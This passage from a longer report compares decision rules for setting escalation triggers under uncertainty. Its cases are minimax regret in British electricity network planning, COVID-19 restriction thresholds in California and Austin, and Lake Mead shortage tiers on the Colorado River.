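| Decision | Scenario A | Scenario B | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
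| Build neither | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Build one | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Build both | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A planner who considers X alone builds it, because the highest regret is 3 with it and 4 without it. The same is true of Y. But a planner who considers X and Y together builds only one. A planner who minimizes expected cost can decide on each project separately, and so builds both if the probability of scenario B is above 3/7 and neither if it is below.

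Building only one may be a sensible hedge, and it resembles the diversification that Manski recommends for medical treatments. However, the result then depends on how planners group their decisions. When there are many reinforcements to assess, NESO may split the country into regions to simplify the computation, and it analyses each region separately. The method would approve both X and Y if they were in different regions, but only one if they were in the same region.

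### Adding an option to the alarm example

The same defect can change an escalation trigger. In the earlier alarm example, minimax regret favoured following the alarm. Suppose the agency can also install a permanent protective measure, which it must build before monitoring starts. The measure costs 8 if the situation is safe and 0 if it is dangerous.

| Rule | Cost if safe | Cost if dangerous | Highest regret without the measure | Highest regret with it |
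|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always escalate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Follow the alarm | 0.4 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Never escalate | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Permanent measure | 8 | 0 | – | 8 |

Among these rules, the choice moves from following the alarm to always escalating. The agency stops using the alarm because the measure is on the list, even though it doesn't build the measure. Following the alarm had minimized the maximum regret because regret subtracts the cost that the agency can't avoid, which was 4 in the dangerous state. Now the lowest available cost in that state is 0, so there is nothing to subtract and minimax regret gives the same answer as the worst-case rule.

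No probability of danger would justify this choice. With the measure available, following the alarm has a lower expected cost than always escalating if the probability is below 75 per cent, and the measure has a lower one if it is above 50 per cent. (An agency willing to randomise would build the measure with probability 0.375 and otherwise follow the alarm, so the measure would no longer be an unused option.)

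Once monitoring begins, the agency can no longer build the measure. If it recalculated its regrets then, it would go back to following the alarm. An agency that sets a trigger by minimax regret should therefore record which options it compared, and check whether the trigger changes when it removes the options it does not intend to use.

### Two scenarios out of 19

Anderson and Zachary also showed that when a planner chooses n continuous quantities, such as the capacities of n power lines, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice. This holds for both costs and regrets if the feasible choices form a convex set, the solution is unique and each scenario's curve has a single valley.

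With one quantity to choose, regret in each scenario falls as capacity approaches the ideal level for that scenario and rises beyond it. At the minimax choice, buying less would raise regret in one scenario, and buying more would raise it in another. These two scenarios determine the choice. The others could change without affecting it, as long as their regrets stayed below the maximum. With two quantities, three scenarios are enough to rule out any improvement, and with n quantities, n + 1 are enough.

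Britain's purchases of generating capacity are a real example. Each year the operator recommends how much capacity the government should secure for a future winter. Its 2015 report, for the winter of 2019–20, used five core scenarios and 14 variations on them, such as a colder winter. The cost in each scenario was

£17,000 × expected unmet demand in MWh + £49,000 × capacity in MW.

On these figures, an extra megawatt is worth buying if the system would otherwise be short of power for about 2.9 hours over the winter. The minimax-regret recommendation was 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that this figure depended only on the two most extreme variations, and not on the other 17 scenarios, which included all five core ones.

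After seeing the analysis, the operator examined the issue at length in its 2017 report and found that year's recommendation robust. In 2021 the government's panel of technical experts was still concerned that the two decisive scenarios might be too extreme. Even without probabilities, somebody had to judge how cold a winter to include.

A trigger is also a single number. If the regret in each scenario grows as the trigger moves away from the ideal value for that scenario, at most two scenarios determine the minimax-regret trigger, one in which the response would come too late and one in which it would come too early. An agency could therefore improve its central scenarios without changing the trigger.

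The limit of n + 1 does not apply to yes-or-no decisions like those in the Network Options Assessment. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects in which all five scenarios affect the decision. With all five, minimax regret rejects every project. If the planner leaves out any one scenario, the rule approves at least one project, and which projects it approves depends on the scenario left out.

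### The case for regret

As in the alarm example, costs that no decision can change don't affect regret, which is especially useful in energy planning. If many British homes switch to hydrogen heating, someone will have to pay for the hydrogen network however much electricity capacity the planners buy. That bill could determine the capacity decision under the worst-case rule, but planners who use regret don't have to estimate it.

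Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules in randomly generated problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would average 0.325, so minimax regret came close to the best possible result without using the probabilities.

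Several theorists have defended minimax regret with axioms, starting with the mathematician John Milnor in 1951 and including the economist Takashi Hayashi in 2008. In 2011 Stoye listed eight axioms that together imply the rule. They replace the usual requirement, that adding an option must never change the decision unless the new option is chosen, with weaker ones. One of these imposes the requirement only when some existing option does at least as well as the new one in every scenario.

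This axiom helps identify which added options can change the result. A proposal that isn't the cheapest in any scenario can't change it. The permanent measure could, because it set a new lowest cost in the dangerous state. Whether this sensitivity to added options is a defect depends partly on who writes the list. An agency comparing its own realistic options may reasonably want to know how much better it could have done. When competing firms write the list, each can change the standard by which the planner judges the others.

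### Putting limits on the probabilities

Anderson and Zachary propose a compromise between refusing to use probabilities and stating them exactly. The planner chooses a few core scenarios and groups more extreme ones around them. The planner then sets limits, for example that an extreme scenario is no more likely than its core scenario, and solves

min over x of max over p in P of Σ p(s) · f(x, s), summed over all s,

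where P is the set of probabilities within the limits and f is either cost or regret. With no limits, this is the ordinary minimax rule. If the limits leave only one set of probabilities, it is expected cost. At most n + 1 groups determine the answer for n continuous quantities, but several scenarios in each group can now contribute, so a core scenario is less likely to drop out.

In the alarm example, suppose the agency will say only that danger is no more likely than safety. With the permanent measure as an option, the highest expected regret is 2.8 for following the alarm, 4 for always escalating, 5 for never escalating and 8 for the permanent measure. The agency follows the alarm whether or not the measure is available. It would do so with any upper limit on the probability of danger between about 8 and 75 per cent, so it needs much less information than a precise estimate would require.

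Limiting the probabilities doesn't generally stop unused options from affecting the choice. A planner can avoid this problem completely by applying the limits to costs instead of regrets, because each option's score then depends only on its own costs. However, costs that no decision can change then affect the choice again, though only as far as the limits allow.

### Maximum and mean regret in emissions policy

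A planner can also check how much a decision depends on the extremes by calculating both maximum and mean regret. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) did this for climate policy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built 100 models of the climate and the economy from published components, found the best path of emissions cuts for each, and tested every path in all 100 models.

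The path with the lowest maximum regret and the path with the lowest mean regret are nearly identical until 2050, when both reach zero net carbon dioxide emissions. They then diverge, and the path with the lowest mean regret waits several more decades before removing more carbon dioxide than the world emits. The agreement before 2050 suggests that the near-term advice isn't due to a single extreme model. The advice for later decades depends much more on which measure of regret is used.

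Emitting too much leads to far more regret than emitting too little. Exceeding a model's best level of cumulative emissions by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon causes about four times the average regret, and about 15 times the maximum regret, of falling short by the same amount. The highest regrets come mainly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. These models also raise the average, so it partly depends on how many of them the researchers included.

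Rennels and colleagues also calculated the path with the highest average welfare when all the models have equal weight. It reaches zero emissions nearly 30 years later. They attribute the difference to aversion to regret, but that can't be the whole explanation. Anderson and Zachary point out that minimising average regret is the same as minimising average cost, because the two differ by an amount that no decision can change. With equal weights, the same options and the same units, the path with the lowest average regret should therefore also have the highest average welfare. The equal-weight path was not one of the 100 candidates, so the gap may come from the shorter list of options or from how Rennels and colleagues measured regret.

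Adding a model to this study would add both a scenario and a candidate path, so it could change the minimax-regret choice in either of the ways Anderson and Zachary describe.

### What NESO uses now

NESO has been looking for a method to replace least worst regret. Its first Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP) will use a single energy pathway for the near term instead of several scenarios. NESO thought a risk-averse method that compares scenarios might not suit this plan, especially if Britain has to build lines before the need for them is certain.

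Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, reviewed the alternatives for NESO and recommended *robust Bayesian analysis*. In this method, analysts assign probabilities to the scenarios, find the option with the lowest expected cost, and repeat with many sets of probabilities. Stan Zachary was one of the reviewers, so the review is not fully independent of his earlier criticism.

The reviewers tested both methods on data representing a past assessment, with four scenarios and 32 combinations of five reinforcements. Least worst regret selected all five reinforcements, as did expected cost for 99.4 per cent of the scenario probabilities tried. When the reviewers raised the cost of building all five by £10 million, or 0.04 per cent, in one scenario, least worst regret left out one reinforcement. Expected cost left out the same one for 57 per cent of the probabilities and still selected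 all five for most of the rest.

This example is weaker evidence against least worst regret than it first appears, because the small change also altered the new method's most frequent choice. The two plans cost almost the same, and any rule has to switch between them at some point. The new method's real advantage is that it shows how the choice depends on beliefs about the scenarios. Palmer and colleagues call the percentages "confidence", but they depend on how the analysts sampled the probabilities. The 57 per cent figure is the share of sampled combinations that favoured a plan, not the probability that the plan is right.

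On 15 April 2026 Ofgem approved the March 2025 method for an interim plan for the 2030s, and that method still included least worst regret (Ofgem, *Approval of the Second Transitional Centralised Strategic Network Plan (tCSNP2) Refresh Methodology*, 2026). NESO published the plan, which recommended 43 projects, on 30 June, according to SP Energy Networks' *Beyond 2030* (2026). A committee of senior staff made the final decisions, confirming the recommendations and concentrating on marginal and sensitive cases (NESO, *Beyond 2030*, 2026).

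The other method applies to the full plan, due by the end of 2028. Under NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026), planners compare complete network designs on one chosen pathway and select one by cost-benefit analysis. They can then vary assumptions such as construction costs, delivery dates and the weather, and may test the design on other pathways. This is closer to a nominal policy with stress tests than to minimax regret. An extreme scenario can no longer determine the choice by itself, but much more depends on whether the chosen pathway is right. Ofgem (2026) has given NESO until 31 December 2027 to propose a framework for the stress tests.

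The trigger has also changed, and a reinforcement in the preferred design now generally goes ahead if work on it must begin within three years, and otherwise waits for the next plan. The new plan follows a three-year cycle, according to NESO's *The Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP) methodology explained* (2026), so a mistaken decision to wait may last three years instead of one. Developers may also be able to influence the trigger, because a project with a longer stated construction time has to start sooner. Ofgem has given NESO until 30 October 2026 to agree a process for checking these dates.

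## Reopening California during COVID-19: stress-testing 78 sets of rules

British network planners compare a few scenarios and choose the option whose maximum regret is lowest. With thousands of scenarios, that maximum could come from a single extreme simulation, so an analyst may prefer a measure less sensitive to extreme cases. Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues (2021) used such a measure in *Reopening California*, which applied Robust Decision Making to COVID-19 restrictions. They simulated 78 rules in 20,000 futures and judged each rule by the level of regret it exceeded in only a quarter of those futures.

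California's plan, the Blueprint for a Safer Economy, was a set of escalation triggers. From August 2020 it put each county in one of four tiers according to its weekly cases, its share of positive tests and other measures. To leave the strictest tier, a county needed fewer than 7 new cases a day per 100,000 people and fewer than 8 per cent of tests positive. On 1 February 2021, 99 per cent of Californians lived in counties in that tier. Vaccination was under way, and the researchers asked whether the thresholds should change as more people were vaccinated.

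### One model and 20,000 futures

The study uses a *compartmental model*, which divides the population into groups such as susceptible, infected, in hospital and recovered, and calculates how fast people move between them. Leaving aside people who lose their immunity, the equation for the susceptible share S is

dS/dt = −λS − ωS,

where λ is the rate at which susceptible people catch the virus and ω is the rate at which they get vaccinated. The infection rate λ rises with the number of infectious people and with contacts at home, at work, at school and elsewhere. Restrictions have six levels. Level 1 means none, and at level 6 schools and non-essential businesses close and everyone except essential workers has to stay at home. Each level changes the contacts. Closing schools, for example, reduces contacts at school and at work but increases them at home.

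The researchers fitted the model to California's deaths from March to December 2020 and kept 100 sets of parameter values consistent with them. Past data gave little information about six other inputs: how well vaccines prevent transmission, how people behave after vaccination, how many accept a vaccine, how fast the state can supply it, how long immunity lasts, and how transmissible the virus becomes. The researchers drew 200 combinations of these inputs, spread evenly over the ranges they considered plausible. Pairing each parameter set with each combination gave 20,000 futures, and simulating all 78 rules in every future took 1.56 million runs.

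The April 2021 working paper, also called *Reopening California*, gives a range for transmissibility from 25 per cent lower to 50 per cent higher. A variant that spread even faster would fall outside all 20,000 futures. This was a practical concern because the second half of the simulated year was July to December 2021, when the Delta variant dominated worldwide, according to *WHO Global Situational Alert System*.

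### How the 78 rules differ

Every rule sets the restrictions by the same formula until vaccination reaches a chosen coverage, when they end:

restriction level = 1 + min(1,000 × x × p, 5)

Here p is the estimated *prevalence*, the share of the population infected at the time, and x is the level of caution. When x is 1, restrictions rise by one level for every 0.1 per cent of the population infected. With a higher x, each level begins at a lower prevalence. The strictest level begins at 1 per cent when x is 0.5, 0.083 per cent when x is 6, and 0.021 per cent when x is 24.

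The researchers placed California on this scale by multiplying its threshold of 7 daily cases per 100,000 by an illness duration of 14 days. That gives a prevalence of about 0.1 per cent and a level of caution of about 5, so they used a constant level of 6 as their baseline.

Each rule starts at one of six levels of caution between 0.5 and 24. Six rules keep that level throughout. Another 36 cut it to 50 or 10 per cent of its starting value on 10 March, 4 July or 26 September 2021. The remaining 36 lower it gradually as vaccination proceeds, halving it by the time coverage reaches 40, 50 or 60 per cent.

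Even the rules with dates keep responding to cases before and after the change. Every plan in the test responded to cases, so the analysis compared fixed triggers with triggers that change. *Robust Decision Making in Health Policy* (2022), a dissertation that includes the California analysis, therefore overstates the result when it describes adaptive plans as superior to non-adaptive ones.

### Regret for deaths and regret for days

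In each future, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues compared each of the 78 sets of rules with the best one. They calculated one regret for deaths per 100,000 people and another for the number of days with any restrictions, a proxy for social and economic harm. They also calculated regrets for infections, years of life lost and income. They never added these regrets together, so they didn't have to decide how many days of restrictions are worth one life.

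Each rule then has 20,000 regrets for each outcome, and the researchers take the 75th percentile. Using the 100th percentile would amount to minimax regret, and using the mean would treat every future as equally likely. They report that changing the percentile altered some rankings but not their main conclusion.

The 75th percentile gives no weight to how bad the worst 5,000 futures are, which makes it a strange choice for a planner who fears a catastrophic wave. Like satisficing robustness, it depends on which kinds of future the analysts sampled most heavily.

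A rule is *dominated* if another rule does at least as well on both deaths and days and better on at least one. The rest are *non-dominated*, and choosing among them means trading deaths against days. The test compares percentiles, and the 75th percentile for deaths may come from a different future than the 75th percentile for days. A rule that dominates another in this sense could still do worse on both measures in some futures.

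### Which rules survived

The regrets below are 75th percentiles from the full list in the working paper.

| Starting caution | Later change | Regret, deaths per 100,000 | Regret, days of restrictions | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | None | 0 | 252 | No |
| 24 | Halved by 50% vaccination (steeper version) | 3 | 240 | No |
| 24 | Cut by 90% on 26 September | 5 | 225 | No |
| 24 | Cut by 90% on 4 July | 9 | 213 | No |
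| 6 (baseline) | None | 12 | 238 | Yes |
| 6 | Halved on 10 March | 24 | 211 | Yes |
| 24 | Cut by 90% on 10 March | 26 | 161 | No |
| 3 | None | 28 | 209 | Yes |

A rule that starts at 24 and drops to 2.4 in late September has a regret of 5 deaths per 100,000, compared with 12 for the baseline, and 13 fewer days, even though the baseline looks like a reasonable compromise. In a state of about 39 million people, that difference of 7 deaths per 100,000 is roughly 2,700 people. The constant rule at 3 does worse still, with 2 more deaths per 100,000 and 48 more days than the rule that starts at 24 and drops to 2.4 in March. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues found that, among the constant rules, only those at the strict and lax extremes were not dominated.

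Loosening the threshold didn't help by itself. A state that started at 6 and halved its caution in March would double its regret for deaths and save only 27 days. Twelve of the 13 listed rules that start at 6 are dominated, whether or not they loosen later. The exception cuts caution by 90 per cent in March and has a regret of 71 deaths. On these figures, the main fault in a rule like California's was starting too lax.

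Nascimento de Lima, Vardavas and colleagues later drew more general advice from the same simulations. *Reopening Under Uncertainty* (2022) recommends gradual changes over abrupt ones. The published figures only partly support this. The one-step cut on 4 July (9 deaths, 213 days) does better than the steeper of the two rules that start at 24 and loosen around 40 per cent vaccination (10 deaths, 222 days).

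### Why a strict trigger adds few days

Raising a constant level of caution from 6 to 24 removes the regret for deaths but adds only 14 days of restrictions. The formula helps explain why. Suppose level 4 is just strict enough to stop the epidemic from growing. Prevalence then settles where the formula gives level 4, at 3 ÷ (1,000 × x). That is 0.05 per cent of the population when x is 6 and 0.0125 per cent when x is 24. The restrictions are the same in both cases, but the higher level of caution results in a quarter as many infections. This comparison changes at very low levels of caution, because so many people catch the virus that immunity also slows its spread.

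Counting days gives a day of limited indoor dining the same weight as a day of staying at home. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues argue that their findings hold for any measure of cost that rises with the level of restriction. That doesn't follow from a comparison of days alone, because 100 days at level 6 could easily cost more than 110 days at level 2. The problem is less worrying, though, because they report that doubling the level of caution doesn't double the loss of income either.

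The case for loosening the trigger over time is that the most vulnerable people are vaccinated first. The virus is about ten times as deadly for people over 50 as for younger people, so once the most vulnerable have immunity, the same number of cases leads to fewer deaths. It then takes more cases to reach the failure threshold, and a fixed case trigger becomes stricter than it needs to be.

The researchers attribute the weakness of fixed thresholds to the structure of the model rather than to California's particular numbers, so they expect it to apply elsewhere. But all 20,000 futures share that structure, so the test covers uncertain parameters well but provides little evidence about how the rules would perform under a different model. For example, these equations never allow the virus to disappear completely, so they can't represent a short, severe lockdown that eliminates it, as the researchers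 acknowledge in discussing New Zealand.

### Austin's hospital trigger

A city that needs a specific number can instead search for the best trigger within one model. Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, did this for Austin, Texas, at the request of the mayor and the county judge. In their model the city switches between two states. In a lockdown, transmission is 90 per cent below its level before the restrictions, and in the relaxed state it is 40 per cent below. They looked for the triggers that minimise the expected days of lockdown, subject to

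P(hospital patients exceed capacity at any time) ≤ 0.01.

The signpost is the seven-day average of new daily COVID-19 hospital admissions. For a hospital capacity of about 3,240 beds, the best rule starts a lockdown when the average passes 80 before 30 September 2020, or 215 after that date. The lockdown ends when the average drops below the trigger and patients fill less than 60 per cent of capacity. An arbitrary trigger of 50 would also have protected the hospitals, but would have added more than 150 days of lockdown.

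| Policy in Austin | Days of lockdown | Deaths by September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown throughout | 555 | 81 |
| Optimised triggers | 135 | 2,929 |
| No lockdown after 1 May 2020 | 38 | 2,957, plus deaths from lack of care |
| Optimised triggers, vulnerable people less well protected | 346 | 6,527 |

Compared with no further lockdown, the optimised triggers save few lives beyond those of patients who would have gone without care when demand exceeded capacity by 80 per cent. Compared with lockdown throughout, they result in about seven more deaths for each day of lockdown avoided. Duque and colleagues stress that their rule isn't designed to minimise deaths.

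Austin's trigger also loosens over time, but for a different reason than California's best rules. The Austin model includes no vaccine before September 2021, so the population becomes immune through infection, and a third wave subsides without another lockdown. Without a vaccine, delaying an infection often just moves it to a later month. If a vaccine is coming, the delay can save a life, which gives the city a reason to set a much lower trigger. In the California study, which includes vaccination, the low early trigger is worth having.

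Duque and colleagues also checked how much their triggers depended on their assumptions. The triggers still worked reasonably well if transmission in the relaxed state was only 20 per cent below normal. They failed if shielding reduced vulnerable people's infection risk by 80 per cent instead of 95. The best triggers would then have been 30 a day until the end of July and 110 after that. A city that couldn't tell which assumption was right but insisted on protecting its hospitals either way would have had to choose triggers close to this lower pair. That would resemble the worst-case planner's choice of a lower trigger for intensive care, though here the extra caution would mean months of lockdown.

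The California test assumes unlimited hospital capacity, so it doesn't penalize a rule for patients turned away when hospitals are overwhelmed. Its six starting levels are also too far apart to give a city a precise trigger.

### How optimising used up the spare beds

Austin adopted a staged version of the system in May 2020. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) describe it and test it against other rules in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*. The four stages, from mildest to strictest, are blue, yellow, orange and red. The researchers judge a day in each stage to be ten times as bad as a day in the stage below, so one day of red is as bad as 1,000 days of blue. In their October 2020 analysis, the best triggers that kept patients within 331 intensive care beds in at least 95 per cent of the simulations were 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day.

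| Rule | Signpost | Median days in red | Chance of running out of ICU beds | Median peak of ICU patients | 95th percentile of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | Admissions | 14 | 2.7% | 255 | 317 |
| Optimised, two stages | Admissions | 65 | 1.7% | 268 | 309 |
| Based on French thresholds | Share of ICU beds in use | 39 | 38% | 312 | 426 |
| Based on Harvard thresholds | New cases | 42 | 0.0% | 122 | 157 |

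The French-style rule leads to more days in red than the four-stage rule and a much higher chance of running out of beds, because intensive care fills up too late to give a useful warning. The two-stage rule has only yellow and red, and its 65 days in red suggest that intermediate stages are valuable. Yang and colleagues regard the Harvard-style rule as overly restrictive, since it keeps the city in red four weeks longer for protection it didn't need.

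Later that month, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive care beds from 331 to 200 because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The optimised rule's median peak of 255 patients would have been well over that capacity, while the Harvard-style rule would have stayed within it in at least 95 per cent of simulations. An error in the capacity figure matters more for the optimised rule than for a cautious one, because an optimiser that minimises restrictions uses up whatever spare capacity its constraint allows. The estimate of general beds had already changed too. Duque and colleagues assumed about 3,240, but the hospitals put their total COVID-19 capacity at 1,500 during the surge of June 2020. Both optimisations treated the failure threshold as fixed, although it was uncertain.

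The modellers recalculated, and Austin moved to red under the lower triggers on 23 December 2020. The number of intensive care patients kept rising for 20 days and peaked just below 200 on 12 January 2021. Yang and colleagues count this as a narrow success. They add that by March 2021 Austin's county had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas. They also note that the Austin area spent the fewest days under state-ordered restrictions that winter of the state's 22 hospital regions.

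This is some of the best evidence that a rule of this kind can work in practice, but it comes from one city and was reported by the people who designed and used the system. Counties also differ in age, income and working conditions, so comparing their death rates can't isolate the effect of the triggers. The World Health Organization has reviewed its own weekly alert levels for 237 countries, territories and areas by comparing them with later hospital data and the timing of surges. This can show whether an alert came early enough, but not whether the restrictions that followed did more good than harm.

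### Early signals and reliable signals

Sydney's trigger was the failure threshold plus the expected decline during the lead time. An epidemic grows by multiplication, so the planner has to divide:

trigger = failure threshold ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals can cope with 320 admissions a day and that admissions keep growing for 14 days after a lockdown starts, because the people admitted in that time already have the virus or soon catch it at home. The trigger for a lockdown would then be 160 admissions a day if admissions double every 14 days, 80 if they double every 7 days, and about 46 if they double every 5 days. A seven-day average smooths out random jumps and weekend gaps in reporting, but it lags behind the daily figure. With a doubling time of 7 days, the average would be only about 60 when daily admissions reached 80, so a trigger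 based on the average would have to be about 60.

Case counts can give an earlier warning, but Yang and colleagues think they may reflect changes in testing more than changes in the epidemic. Deaths are more reliable but come about three weeks after infection, with further delays in reporting. The number of patients in hospital depends partly on how long each one stays. Yang and colleagues therefore consider new admissions the clearest early signal. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues accept that hospital figures depend less on testing, but point out that their long lag makes rules based on them slower to react to a sudden surge.

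If officials see only a share r of infections, a rule with caution x in the California formula behaves like one with caution r × x. Converting California's threshold to a caution level of 5 assumes that every infection is reported. If only one in ten were reported, as Yang and colleagues assumed for Austin, the true level would be about 0.5. A constant rule at that level has a regret of 93 deaths per 100,000, compared with 12 at the baseline.

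The 78 rules span levels from 0.5 to 24, so they cover a constant reporting rate reasonably well, but not a changing one. If a county doubled its testing and found twice as many cases, the formula would tighten restrictions even though the epidemic was the same. California's actual plan had some protection against this because it also used the share of positive tests, which the simulated rules did not use. None of the six deeply uncertain inputs concerns testing or reporting delay. The Harvard-style rule also had the advantage of a constant reporting rate in Austin's simulations, where one in ten cases was always reported.

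A signpost can also cover the wrong area. *Modelling COVID-19 contagion* simulates lockdowns that begin when England has more than 2,240 estimated cases a day and end when the number drops to 896. Two lockdowns totalling 19 days control the national epidemic, but Leicester still has an outbreak. California set its tiers county by county, while the California model treats the state as a single area. Conversely, an outbreak in one nursing home could push a whole city past its trigger.

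### When the response changes the signal

Restrictions reduce the infections that triggered them, and all of these models include that effect. A low reading during a lockdown therefore doesn't show that reopening is safe. If the same value starts and ends the restrictions, a city can switch back and forth every few weeks. The English example avoids this with a lower value for reopening, while Austin required at least two weeks in each stage.

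The California model allows for more mixing after vaccination and for general changes in transmissibility, but nobody in it chooses to stay at home because cases are rising or to go out more because they are falling. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues write that such reactions would probably add further waves and might even dominate the results. They left them out because they knew of no behavioural model they could apply with confidence. That is a reasonable decision, but it means the 20,000 futures exclude one of the larger uncertainties.

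The Austin model has a related difficulty, because its estimate of how much each stage reduces transmission comes from periods when residents were responding to both the rules and the news. If they are more tired or less frightened the next time, the same stage will reduce transmission less. Publishing the trigger can also change behaviour, which is why Austin's officials publicised theirs almost daily. If people become careful as admissions approach the trigger, the city may never reach it, and critics could then call the trigger unnecessary even though it worked as intended.

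### Officials who changed the rules

One could object that comparing 78 fixed rules over a whole year is artificial, because governments changed their rules. California added a regional stay-at-home order in December 2020, tied its thresholds to vaccination in March 2021, and announced plans in April to drop the whole system on 15 June.

Nascimento de Lima and colleagues reply that such changes were often made without rigorous analysis, and that a state should plan them in advance and test them as part of the rule. They welcomed the March revision because it resembled their better strategies. They also suggest that a state could turn a vaccination-based rule into a simpler timetable if vaccination goes as expected. Planning changes in advance addresses the complaint that fixed thresholds are too rigid, but officials might abandon a moving threshold too. Several of the best rules require a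 government to start at a level of caution about five times California's and then cut it by 90 per cent on a set date. In the simulations, the government makes this cut even if cases are rising that week.

Duque and colleagues are more flexible about triggers, which they say "should guide rather than dictate policy". If a surge comes from a single nursing home, for example, the city could delay the lockdown. That discretion prevents some false alarms, but it also lets officials justify waiting when the surge is real.

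Austin used its discretion less visibly. After the modellers lowered the orange and red triggers in October 2020, the city didn't announce the change until admissions began to rise, because it feared losing public trust. For some weeks, residents who checked the public dashboard saw triggers the city no longer meant to use. The state also limited the city's control over the response. Texas had forced it to relax several restrictions in May 2020, and by 2021 barred counties from limiting businesses to less than half their capacity, however full the hospitals were.

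## Shortage rules on the Colorado River: finding trigger values from simulated failures

The California researchers used simulated futures to rank rules they had already written. Planners can also use simulations to look for trigger values, by identifying the conditions shared by futures in which a policy fails. The US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the large dams on the Colorado River, first did this in a 2012 study and again to prepare operating rules for the period after 2026. But the government adopted two-year rules and a broad framework instead of a long-term set of triggers.

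The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico. Its two main reservoirs are Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, downstream behind Hoover Dam. Arizona, California and Nevada, the Lower Basin states, normally take 7.5 million acre-feet a year from Lake Mead. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover one acre to a depth of one foot, or about 1,233 cubic metres.) Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming make up the Upper Basin.

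### Tiers of cuts

From 2007 to 2026, the level of Lake Mead determined how much water the Lower Basin states had to give up. Each August the Bureau of Reclamation projected the lake's elevation above sea level on 1 January, and that projection set the next year's tier. A drought plan agreed in 2019 added contributions that started at a higher elevation.

| Projected elevation of Lake Mead (feet) | Cut under the 2007 rules (acre-feet a year) | Total with the 2019 plan (acre-feet a year) |
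|---|---|---|
| 1,075 to 1,090 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 1,050 to 1,075 | 333,000 | 533,000 |
| 1,045 to 1,050 | 417,000 | 617,000 |
| 1,025 to 1,045 | 417,000 | 867,000 to 1,017,000 |
| Below 1,025 | 500,000 | 1,100,000 |

The failure thresholds are lower. When Lake Mead falls below 950 feet, Hoover Dam can no longer generate power and can release much less water. The equivalent level for Lake Powell is 3,490 feet, below which water can leave Glen Canyon Dam only through outlet pipes that engineers don't trust for long use. The Interior Department's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) adds a margin of 50 feet at Lake Mead but only 10 at Lake Powell. The Bureau has less freedom to reduce releases from Hoover Dam because it has to deliver water orders it has already approved, so the response there effectively has a longer lead time.

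The Interior Department concluded that the 2007 rules were not robust enough. By August 2026 Lakes Powell and Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since before Powell began to fill in 1963. The main fault was probably the size of the cuts rather than the trigger elevations. Evaporation and other losses at and below Lake Mead are about 1.3 million acre-feet a year, more than the cut in the lowest tier. Higher triggers would have started the cuts sooner, but the cuts would still have been too small to cover those losses.

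### Describing the futures that fail

Scenario discovery is the data-mining step in Robust Decision Making. Analysts mark the failures among their simulated futures, then search for ranges of a few inputs, such as streamflow and demand, that separate most of the failures from the successes. A common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), starts with all the futures and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one end of an input's range, choosing slices whose removal raises the share of failures among the remaining futures.

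Two figures measure the separation. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that the condition captures, and *density* is the share of the captured futures that are failures. In this invented example, a strategy fails in 300 of 1,000 futures:

| Condition | Futures captured | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year | 400 | 270 | 90% | 68% |
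| The same, and a severe drought lasting eight years | 280 | 245 | 82% | 88% |

Adding the drought removes 95 successes from the captured futures, but also 25 failures. If the condition were used as an alarm, those 25 failures would be missed alarms, and any captured successes would be false alarms. An analyst who is worried about missed alarms should therefore prefer the first condition.

Density depends on which futures the analyst simulated, so it isn't the probability that such an alarm would be right. With half as many failing futures of the same kinds, the first condition would still have a coverage of 90 per cent, but its density would fall to 51 per cent. Coverage depends on which kinds of failure the analyst sampled, but not on the overall share of failures.

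### What the 2012 Basin Study found

The Bureau and the seven states began the Colorado River Basin Study in 2010. RAND's *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* describes how Robust Decision Making helped the planners identify vulnerabilities and compare groups of responses. They combined many streamflow sequences with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operations, which gave 23,508 futures. Some sequences came from historical and prehistoric climate records and others from climate models. A monthly model then simulated the river from 2012 to 2060.

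The planners judged the Lower Basin by whether Lake Mead stayed above 1,000 feet. Under the existing rules, the futures in which the basin was vulnerable had a long-run average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year at Lee Ferry, the dividing point between the basins, and at least one eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. The planners called this combination Low Historical Supply because similar conditions had already occurred. In the climate projections, it corresponded to warming of at least 2°F with precipitation below 105 per cent of the historical average, so slightly more rain and snow would not necessarily prevent a failure.

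For the Upper Basin, the minimum was a ten-year average flow of 7.5 million acre-feet a year past the dividing point. The Upper Basin was vulnerable under a different condition, Declining Supply, which appeared only in projections of the future. A planner who tested the rules only against recorded flows would have found the first vulnerability but missed this one.

### From a condition to a trigger

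The condition for the Lower Basin suggests that streamflow is worth monitoring, but planners can't measure its long-run average directly, so the Basin Study's strategies used other signposts. Each year a simulated manager checked the elevations of both lakes and the flow over the previous five years. When these dropped below set values, the manager started the next project on a list, such as water recycling, desalination or farm conservation. Projects that yielded the most water for their cost came first.

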